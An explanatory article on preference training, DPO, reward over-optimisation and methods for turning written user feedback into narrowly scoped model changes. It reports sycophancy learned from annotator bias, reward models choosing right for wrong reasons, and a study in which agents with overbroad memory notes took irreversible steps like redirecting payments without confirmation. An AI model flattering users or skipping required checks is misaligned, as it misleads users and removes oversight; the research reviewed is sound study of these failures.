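# Steering a language model with written feedback and controlling what it learns from preference data

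## Preference training and written feedback

Developers shape a language model's behaviour mainly after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. They use written feedback on the model's behaviour and choices between pairs of answers, and both can go wrong. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who tells an email assistant, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". The assistant should drop emojis from those emails and change nothing else. When Stephan and colleagues simply put feedback of this kind into the prompt, models also applied it where it did not belong.

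The other request comes from a developer who has a large set of paired answers and wants the model to learn everything in it except flattery. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Dolci, a widely used open dataset of paired answers. After training on Dolci, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, tended to adopt the framing of speculative physics questions when it should have corrected them.

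### How preference training works

A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write good answers to sample prompts and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. This requires someone who can write a good answer, but judging answers is often easier, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. Developers therefore collect preference pairs. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Some annotators also record how much better the chosen answer is, but almost everyone discards that information before training.

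From the pairs, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to put out a single number for each answer. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. If one response's reward is higher by 0.2, the probability that it is preferred rises to 55 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

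Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Without a brake it ends badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a model which maximises reward and nothing else ends up giving only its top-scoring answer, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

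expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two sets of probabilities. Here it is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of change, and the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

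The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results so they add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the exponential as the evidence.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other, and β is 0.1. The exponential of 0.2/0.1 is about 7.4, so the odds become 7.4 to 1, and the model gives the higher-reward answer 88 per cent of the time. Always giving that answer would raise the gain in expected reward from 0.076 to 0.1, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.033 to 0.069, so the net gain would fall from 0.043 to 0.031.

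Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 0.2 means that the annotators picked the favoured answer 55 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the model would have picked it at the same rate, but training at β = 0.1 turns their slight preference into a strong one. The starting model still matters a good deal. If the favoured answer had begun a hundred times less likely than its rival, the odds after training would still be about 14 to 1 against it.

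Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, because the new probabilities follow from the reward, one can also calculate the reward from the probabilities. It equals β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so one can put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the pairs. Each step of this method, known as DPO, pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.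 It still optimises an implicit reward, so it shares the problems of learning from pairs.

### What a single score leaves open

If every chosen answer in a dataset is one unit more accurate and one unit more flattering than the rejected one, and the reward is *a* × accuracy + *b* × flattery, the pairs constrain only the sum *a* + *b*. A reward for accuracy alone then fits the data exactly as well as a reward for flattery alone. The two rewards rank answers differently only on new prompts where the accurate answer is blunt and the inaccurate one is flattering. The outcome there depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*, which the pairs don't determine, and a small β amplifies the resulting preference.

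Real datasets are less extreme, but any property that correlates with being chosen earns some reward. According to Lambert, a reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface the annotator used. Bhalla and colleagues write the reward as a combination of scores for separate concepts, which later lets them try to remove a concept.

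Sycophancy, the technical word for flattery and undue agreement, often starts with the annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human preference data, which found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. A reward model that learns this pattern is representing its annotators accurately. The paper also reports a formal result: to a first approximation, training makes the model more agreeable if, among the starting model's own answers, the agreeing ones score higher on average. The evidence from real systems is weaker, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes it as mostly observational, with the causes not yet separated. Adding annotators may not help, because people working under the same conditions may share the same bias, and a quality check that measures agreement between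 them would not detect it.

### What a written critique adds

A critic of the flattering physics answer might write: "The opening praises the idea before checking it. The proposed machine creates energy from nothing. Praise is fine when the physics holds up." This feedback explains where the fault is, why it is a fault and when it would not be one, while a preference pair records only that another answer was preferred.

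Reward models that write a short critique before choosing between two answers can make the right choice for the wrong reason. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model compared two answers on the causes of the French Revolution, judged both factually correct, and chose the better organised one. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Training on labels alone would have given the model full reward. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices, including those made by strong commercial models of 2025. The mismatch was rare on mathematics problems, presumably because bad reasoning seldom produces a correct number, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time. Another language model classified the critiques as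 sound or flawed by comparing each with the human one. The researchers checked this method on only 49 examples, where its best versions were right about nine times in ten, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When they also rewarded the model for matching the main points of the human critique, it chose more accurately than when trained on labels alone.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, quantify the advantage of feedback in words. Their learner must find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *S* options at each step, and receives feedback after every attempt. In the table below, the middle column shows how their measure of difficulty grows, and the last column gives its value, ignoring constant factors, for five steps with ten options each.

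| Feedback after an attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S* to the power *L* | 100,000 |
| Which step went wrong first | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the efficiency gain comes from learning where the mistake is. The theorem requires feedback that is right on average and a learner that can work out which possibilities a comment rules out. A learner gains nothing from random text, and a comment that amounts to "right" or "wrong" is no more efficient than a score. The learner also adapts within its prompt, with no change to its weights, so the theorem does not carry over to training. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude that it remains unclear when verbal feedback makes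 learning more efficient.

Written feedback carries much more information than preference pairs, but most training uses pairs. Lambert explains that written critiques are harder to collect and that developers make little use of them. Stephan and colleagues stress how easy verbal feedback is to give, but they are describing a different kind of feedback. A single sentence about emojis takes a few seconds to write and covers thousands of future emails, while a careful critique of each of ten thousand answers takes a great deal of skilled time. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the wording they preserve, from those that keep the whole critique down to preference pairs, which compress it the most. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) belongs near the top of that ranking, since it trains a model on the comments themselves and never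 converts them into a number. Keeping the words carries a risk, because a model that learns to act on critiques may also act on mistaken ones.

### Over-optimisation

Even if annotators' judgement were perfect, a reward model would make errors because it learns from a finite number of pairs. An answer can therefore score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stronger optimisation for high scores turns up more overrated answers. Here, the score used in training is the proxy reward, and the trusted score it stands in for is the expert reward. Both rise early in training, but past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it, and in their experiments the KL penalty helped no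 more than stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. More data postpones the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best attainable improvement follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by about 40 per cent.

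### The two tasks and how to judge them

To meet the emoji request, a developer has to turn a remark into a lasting change that applies in every case it was meant for and no others. To meet the flattery request, the developer has to find out what a set of preference pairs will teach the model, then block some of those lessons or strengthen others. Success at either could make the model more capable, safer, both or neither.

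Here, a capability gain is a better result on work whose quality can be checked, such as mathematics, code or answers that experts grade. It has to appear on prompts outside the training set and exceed what the same model achieves by a simpler method, such as putting the feedback in its prompt. A safety benefit is a reduction in behaviour that could do harm, such as helping with dangerous requests or endorsing a user's false beliefs. It should hold up in situations unlike those in training, and it should not come from the model merely becoming less useful.

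Gains in capability are poor evidence of gains in safety, and vice versa. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved results on almost all their language tests, so training with a safety purpose can also improve capability. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci's preference pairs raised their models' scores on general benchmarks but also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, but a single overall refusal rate would not have distinguished it from the increased compliance with harmful ones.

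## Turning a written complaint into a change of limited scope

The easiest way to act on the emoji complaint is to include it in the prompt for every request. This needs no training, and a developer can undo it by deleting a sentence. A program can also search for wording that works better, which is called automatic prompt optimisation. But the model then has to infer from each request whether the sentence about the boss applies. Researchers call it overgeneralisation when a model applies feedback in situations the feedback was not meant for.

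### Leaving the feedback in the prompt

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested cases close to the emoji request. They gave ten models profiles of users who liked emojis, jokes or a nickname, then asked for formal letters on those users' behalf, such as to a tax official or a bank. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each letter and kept only clear cases. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 per cent of the preferences it should have left out and 89 per cent of those it should have used. GPT-5.2 was the best at telling the two kinds apart but still misapplied 41 per cent. In two model families, turning on step-by-step reasoning increased both correct and incorrect use. When told to use only the preferences that fitted the task, Gemini 3 Pro misapplied 13 per cent and GPT-5.2 misapplied 22 per cent, while appropriate use fell by less than four percentage points in both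 models.

A letter to a tax official is an easy case because the setting is clearly formal. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) kept the preference and the request the same and changed only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in one situation, and only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list of four in both situations. But when it had to write its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

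Across 1,227 such pairs and eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, the written answers followed the preference in both situations 71 to 92 per cent of the time. Both answers were right in only 4 to 18 per cent of pairs. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share from 18 to 27 per cent. These figures probably understate the models' performance somewhat, because Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer offered both options without choosing, and a real coffee enthusiast might well prefer to skip the urn. Even so, the gap between choosing a reply and writing one is large.

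Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, identified the cause of this gap. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, correctly labelled 99 per cent of the unsuitable preferences in Yoon and colleagues' data when labelling was its only task. When it wrote the letters, those same preferences had an average leakage score of 9.4 out of 10. The researchers compared the probabilities of the labels "apply" and "suppress" under different instructions, and found that merely telling the model it would have to write an answer afterwards favoured "apply", although the model could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences. Making it decide before writing cut Gemma's leakage to 1.8, but it also dropped more of the preferences it should have used. Subtracting a fixed amount from the "apply" score reduced leakage with less of this side effect, but requires access to the model's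 probabilities.

### Revise and imitate

Training can make a change permanent, so the prompt needs nothing extra. In the oldest method, a model rewrites an answer using a critique and is then trained to give the rewritten answer directly. Scheurer and colleagues introduced this method for summaries in 2022. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) extended it to code and named it Imitation learning from Language Feedback.

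In one example, the task is to write a program that adds up every other number in a list. The model's program adds up all of them, and a person writes a critique explaining the mistake and how to fix it. A second copy of the model, trained to carry out such corrections, rewrites the program. If the rewrite passes the task's automatic tests, it becomes a training example, and the original model learns to produce it from the task description without the critique. Later methods often keep the critique in the training prompt, as Tayal and colleagues explain, so that the model also learns how to turn a critique into a correction.

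Chen and colleagues used 44 critiques to train the correcting copy and 78 more to produce training examples. They tested their 6-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks from MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems. It solved 36 per cent at the first attempt, ten points more than the 26 per cent it solved without further training. Training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered the score to 22 per cent, so using that version as the baseline would overstate the gain. Training on corrections written by people gave 33 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model learned more from its own rewrites because they were closer to what it would have written.

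This was a capability gain, measured by automatic tests on new tasks. It offers little evidence about scope, since a critique of one faulty program applies to little beyond that program. The emoji complaint, by contrast, is a rule that applies only in some situations. If every training example is an emoji-free email to the boss, a model that drops emojis everywhere fits the data perfectly.

### Revise and compare

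A rewrite can also form a preference pair with the original answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in long answers and to tick reasons for each. Llama-3.1-8B, which had written the answers, then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each pair consisted of two consecutive versions, with the later one marked as chosen. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

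Ordinary preference pairs usually differ in many ways, so training can reward flattery along with accuracy. Here the two versions differ in one passage, so it is much clearer what made the second one better. Marking passages added little work for annotators. They took 419 seconds on average to compare two answers, and 455 seconds to compare them and mark passages.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on different kinds of data, had people compare their outputs, and converted the judgments into Elo ratings. The model trained on the step-by-step pairs scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary pairs scored 1465. Under the usual Elo formula, the first model would win about 73 per cent of comparisons between the two. With only 263 human comparisons, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points, but an automatic judge that made ten times as many comparisons found a larger gap than the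 human judges did.

Training the model to imitate the finished rewrites did not improve it; it scored 1377, compared with 1383 before training. Adding preference training on pairs of the first and last versions raised the score to 1612. Including the intermediate steps added only 22 more points, which could be chance. Standard DPO on such similar pairs sometimes made the model degenerate badly, so the researchers used a variant designed for small differences.

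Highlighting shows the model which part of an answer is at fault, but not which other prompts would make the same wording a fault, because the data contain no cases where that wording would have been welcome.

### Building the scope into the data

Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), a method that Stephan and colleagues proposed in 2024, supplies those missing cases. The only human work it needs is a single sentence of feedback.

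First, GPT-4 lists categories of request slightly broader than the feedback. For the emoji complaint these might include workplace messages and emails asking for time off. Within each category it writes some prompts where the feedback applies and others that look similar but where it does not. A third set of prompts comes from an existing collection of unrelated requests. The three sets might look like this for the emoji complaint:

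| Set | Example prompt | Goal of training |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Email my boss to ask for Friday off | Prefer the revised answer to the original |
| Near scope | Text a colleague about our boss's birthday party | Keep the original answer |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Keep the original answer |

Next, the model answers every prompt without seeing the feedback. For the in-scope prompts it then revises its answer to follow the feedback, and each revision and original form a preference pair. Training minimises a combined loss:

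loss = DPO loss (in scope) + λ₁ × SFT loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × SFT loss (near scope)

The DPO loss falls as the model favours the revised emails more strongly over the originals. The SFT loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to its original answers, so it rises if the model drifts away from them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily training penalises this drift. Stephan and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.2. They found that both weights had to be above zero, but raising λ₂ beyond 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less while barely helping it avoid applying the feedback where it wasn't relevant.

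The preference part of the loss is powerful, which is why it needs a counterweight. All the chosen answers come from the model revising with the feedback, and all the rejected ones from the model as it was. Stephan and colleagues prove that the best solution for such pairs is

new probability ∝ original probability × (revised probability / original probability)^(1/β)

where the revised probability is the chance of getting that answer from the revision step. Suppose half the original emails contain an emoji, and clumsy revision only reduces that to 40 per cent. If emails differed in no other way, training all the way to the best solution at β = 1 would leave emojis in 40 per cent of them. At β = 0.1, the value the researchers used, fewer than 2 per cent would have one. The formula amplifies everything else that revision happens to change in the same way, so if the revised emails are also a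 little colder, the trained model may become a lot colder.

To test the method, Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write 50 more, each meant for particular situations. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on one piece at a time. Simple rules could check 14 of the pieces, such as those about length or particular words. For the rest, GPT-4 compared the new answer with the original and scored how much better it followed the feedback, from −1 to 1. Adherence is the average score on prompts where the feedback applied. On the other prompts, any change is unwanted, so the researchers averaged the absolute values of the scores. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus the unwanted change.

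| Method | Adherence in scope | Change outside scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitating revised answers, with examples of when not to change | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

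Stephan and colleagues report a 30 per cent reduction in overgeneralisation. Their scores show unwanted change falling from 0.50 with prompting to 0.15 with their method, which is 35 points or about 70 per cent in relative terms, so the published figure probably refers to points. Adherence fell by about a sixth. DPO without the other two terms did worst on both measures, so examples of where to stay the same seem to help the model follow the feedback where it does apply. However, when the researchers made the model preserve all its word probabilities on out-of-scope prompts, rather than just its original answers, it followed the feedback much less.

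Two features of the test probably make C3PO look better than it would in use. The test prompts came from the same 32 categories as the training prompts, so they provide little evidence about near misses that GPT-4 did not generate. The measure of unwanted change also covers only the behaviour named in the feedback, so a model that stopped using emojis with the boss but started making arithmetic mistakes would get a perfect score. C3PO was tested on Mistral-7B, which is far weaker than current models. Yoon and colleagues and Lu and colleagues tested newer models, but only with preferences in the prompt, so it is unclear how C3PO would compare with careful prompting today.

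### Several rules at once

Developers usually have more than one complaint about a model. C3PO leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them, so a developer can train on each complaint separately and add the resulting changes together. Stephan and colleagues tried this with ten pairs of feedback and found almost no loss in adherence or restraint.

A test with only two rules is easy. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a simpler method in which researchers put feedback in the prompt, collected an answer, removed the feedback and trained the model on that answer. This is a basic form of self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without the feedback as it would have answered with it. Self-distillation can also use users' messages in ordinary conversations. With very little data, the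 paper's method could beat both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning on factual and stylistic tasks. But in early experiments, the model got worse at following earlier rules as feedback accumulated.

Another weakness of self-distillation is that if the model overgeneralises with the feedback in its prompt, training copies the error into the weights. *Sieve* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) reduced this risk by controlling what the model saw while it produced the training answers. The method splits a set of instructions into separate rules, generates questions from just three examples, and has a model check whether each rule applies to each question. The model then answers with only the relevant rules in its prompt, and learns to give the same answers without any rules.

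Asawa and colleagues tested this on a shop with 30 discount rules, such as 15 per cent off for pensioners who spend at least $50. After training, the model calculated 36 per cent of prices correctly. A version that had seen all 30 rules while producing the training answers got 30 per cent right. Its score stayed below 36 per cent even when its training questions came from the same generator as the test, so leaving out irrelevant rules probably mattered more than realistic questions. The method requires a model that can already use the rules. Llama-3.1-8B got fewer than 5 per cent of prices right with the rules in its prompt, and training did not help.

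It is fairly easy to tell when a discount rule applies because the rule states its own conditions. Feedback like "Be gentler with me" doesn't state any, and a model that checks whether such feedback is relevant may make the same mistakes as one that has it in its prompt.

### Testing inside, near and far from the scope

Before releasing a change, a developer should test it on cases inside its scope, just outside it and far from it. For the emoji complaint, the in-scope cases should include emails that name the boss without using the word "boss", and replies in the middle of a long thread. Prompting is the baseline to compare against on these cases, because it achieved the highest adherence in Stephan and colleagues' test.

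The most informative tests just outside the scope are pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as an email to the boss and an email to a friend with the same news. A model should get credit only if it handles both correctly, as in Lu and colleagues' test, because a model that never uses emojis would always pass on the email to the boss. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) applies a similar two-sided standard to recommendations, which should keep a remembered preference where it fits and respect the limits set by the task or by other people. The tests should also have the model write full answers, because Claude Opus 5 handled 66 per cent of Lu and colleagues' pairs correctly when choosing from a list, but only 9 per cent when writing.

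Tests far from the scope of the change should cover general ability as well as the behaviour in the feedback. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms of self-distillation for teaching a small model lessons about a simple navigation game. The older method trained the model on answers written with the lessons in the prompt. The newer method had the model write its own answers without the lessons, then corrected those answers word by word. The newer method raised the share of games won from 6 to 27 per cent and left the model's score on an unrelated instruction-following test almost unchanged, at 67 per cent. The older method raised the share of games won to 23 per cent but lowered the score on the unrelated test by about two points. A developer who tested only the game would have missed this small loss.

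The most worrying changes can appear in situations that seem unrelated to the feedback. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did minor coding chores for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, and a model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. With its notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible steps, such as changing where a large payment went, without the necessary check in 66 to 81 per cent of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1 per cent without the notes. It also missed 29 per cent of errors in users' mathematics after they had asked for kindness about a painful event, up from 22 per cent.

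These agents kept the feedback in notes rather than in their weights, but a developer who rewrites a user's complaint as a general rule before training could broaden it in the same way. Keeping the user's exact words would not remove the risk, since Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still took unsafe steps in 10 to 60 per cent of cases when given the raw conversation instead of a note. Checking whether the rule sounds too broad would not be enough either, because the ratings of the notes did not reliably predict how often the agents acted unsafely.

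## Learning from users' follow-up messages

The critiques and rules described so far came mostly from people who set out to give feedback. Users also give it in passing. For example, a user asks a chatbot, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", gets the answer "YES, water is wet", and writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint makes the fault clear, even though the user hasn't rated the answer or supplied a better one.

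Users often give feedback in follow-up messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the first message in each conversation, about 36 per cent of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, 55 per cent were new requests, and fewer than 2 per cent expressed satisfaction. Most follow-up messages in these conversations therefore aren't feedback, and a model that learns from the feedback will learn mainly from complaints.

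### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, proposed a way to train on such messages without ratings or a reward model. Each training example consists of the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message. After the user replies, the same model receives the original conversation again, along with the reply, which the prompt describes as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of its old answer would have been if it had known what the user would say. Each token then gets a score:

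score = log (probability with the reply in the prompt / probability without it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the water example, with invented probabilities, suppose adding the complaint to the prompt raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.9. Its score is log(0.9/0.5), or about +0.6. If the probability of the comma that leads into "water is wet" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the comma scores log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The update makes "YES" more likely and the filler after it less likely, whereas a single rating would have raised or lowered the probability of the whole answer.

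The method is also a form of self-distillation. The model with the reply in its prompt acts as a self-teacher, and training moves the model without the reply towards it by minimising

loss = sum over tokens of KL(model without the reply ‖ self-teacher)

The self-teacher stays fixed during each update. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the two kinds of update are the same on average, as long as the model being trained wrote the answer. For example, suppose that after "YES" the model continues with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4, and that the complaint changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are −1.8 for continuing and +0.8 for stopping, and their average under the original probabilities is −0.75. The KL divergence is 0.75, because it always equals the average score with the sign reversed. They call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO.

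SDPO needs only one extra pass through the model, while most of the earlier methods generate a revised answer. But the self-teacher can fix only what the model can already fix when it sees the complaint, which limits the gain. The scores can also be extreme. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, developed a similar method and capped the size of the log-ratios. In their experiments with chat users the cap was 1, so the filler's −1.8 would count as −1. In a separate test with tools, half the answers eventually ran past the length limit without a cap, compared with a fifth with one.

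### Training on logged conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. Around 6,000 had no follow-up message. The team trained four small open models on about 50,000 interactions from the other 14,000.

The table below gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the percentage of answers that an AI judge prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify. The hard prompts come from Arena-Hard and cover mathematics and coding. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

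| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Only the first gain on AlpacaEval is large, and the same model got worse at the hard prompts. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval is about six of the 541 prompts. AlpacaEval measures what a judge likes, so the last two columns are better evidence of capability, and no score in them changed by more than 1.5 points. The gains did not come from copying ChatGPT. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

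GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those answers, which biases the update. The method is meant to correct the model's own mistakes in proportion to how often it makes them. With these logs, the model instead learns to continue answers that ChatGPT began, including openings it would almost never write itself, while its own typical mistakes may not appear. Scoring only the logged tokens adds a second bias, because ChatGPT chose those tokens too and the average score no longer matches the KL divergence. The standard correction gives more weight to answers that the new model is more likely to write than ChatGPT was, but it requires ChatGPT's probabilities, which the logs don't include.

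*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the first bias by showing that the gap between the update from logs and the update from the model's own answers is at most 2 × *G* × *D*, where *G* is the largest update that any one partial answer can cause. *D* measures how far the partial answers in the logs differ from the model's own, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The bound is useful only when the logs come from a similar model.

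Li and colleagues also tested SDPO on logs of each model's own answers, with another model playing the user. Using the model's own answers should remove most of the bias at the start of training, but the results were weak. On a benchmark of learning from past feedback, Qwen3-8B went from 49.2 to 49.6 and Ministral3-14B fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on short requests with short answers but lost 4.6 on long requests with long answers. They were comparing SDPO with their own method, which scored 55.9 with Qwen3-8B and 53.2 with Ministral3-14B, so they may have tuned SDPO less carefully. Still, their results give little reason to expect large gains from SDPO on other data.

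### Follow-ups that are not complaints

A follow-up may have nothing to do with the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined this in a few illustrative examples. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then wrote, "What is 27*4?", all the words in the email scored close to zero, so training would have barely changed the model. When the next message instead asked for a more formal version of a draft, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores.

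Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, with no filtering for feedback, still raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 50.7 but lowered its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore tolerates irrelevant messages fairly well, at least at this scale.

A related request is harder to handle than an irrelevant one. A user may ask for a friendly email to a teammate, then a formal version for a client, and be happy with both. SDPO would use the second message to train the model to make the first email more formal, which could turn a one-off request into a default. This is again a problem of scope, but here no one has specified where the feedback applies.

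Li and colleagues tried to separate these cases by having the model break each message into parts and classify them. A factual correction is a requirement, because every good answer to the original request needs it. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement, and a request for an unrelated poem isn't feedback on the answer. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified only 19 per cent of the parts as requirements and 43 per cent as optional refinements. Their method makes the requirements part of the model's default behaviour and trains a separate component to decide when the optional refinements apply. When they made both part of the default, Ministral3-14B's score on the feedback benchmark fell from 53.2 to 51.1.

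The quality of the messages also matters. An AI annotator judged the first follow-up relevant, specific and usable in 97 per cent of the simulated conversations but only 50 per cent of the real ones. Results with simulated users are therefore probably too optimistic, and they make up nearly all the evidence on personalisation.

### Adapting to one user

A developer can also train a model on one person's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to summarise posts for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the summaries. It chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, or about three updates, and more than 95 per cent of the time after 200. The trained model did at least as well as the original model did when given a full description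 of the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to them.

In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones. This is encouraging because earlier rules weakened in the 2025 workshop paper's experiments. But the simulated users commented only on the preferences under test, which real users rarely do. The judge also had the same description of the user and was told to ignore factual accuracy, so an incorrect summary could win by being shorter and friendlier.

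*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three other small models. On a similar test of writing style, the trained models won 84.5 to 89.0 per cent of comparisons with the originals. They won only 57 to 70 per cent when they had to use personal details users mentioned across several conversations. Hwang and colleagues note that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences a model has learned and whether they will carry over to new situations. In their version, the model writes down guesses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as it gets more evidence. These guesses and a running summary are added to the prompt both during and after training. This improved on plain self-distillation in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. Developers can also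 read and correct the guesses.

Training may not be the quickest way to adapt a model to a user. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, Wang and colleagues counted the sessions a model needed before its first answer suited a simulated user three times in a row. Self-distillation alone took about 30 sessions. Adding a simple reward when the user's reply suggested satisfaction reduced this to 15, or to 10 when three users shared one model. Tools that stored notes without changing the model took about 15. Their self-distillation differs somewhat from SDPO because a model first extracts a hint from each user reply and skips replies without one.

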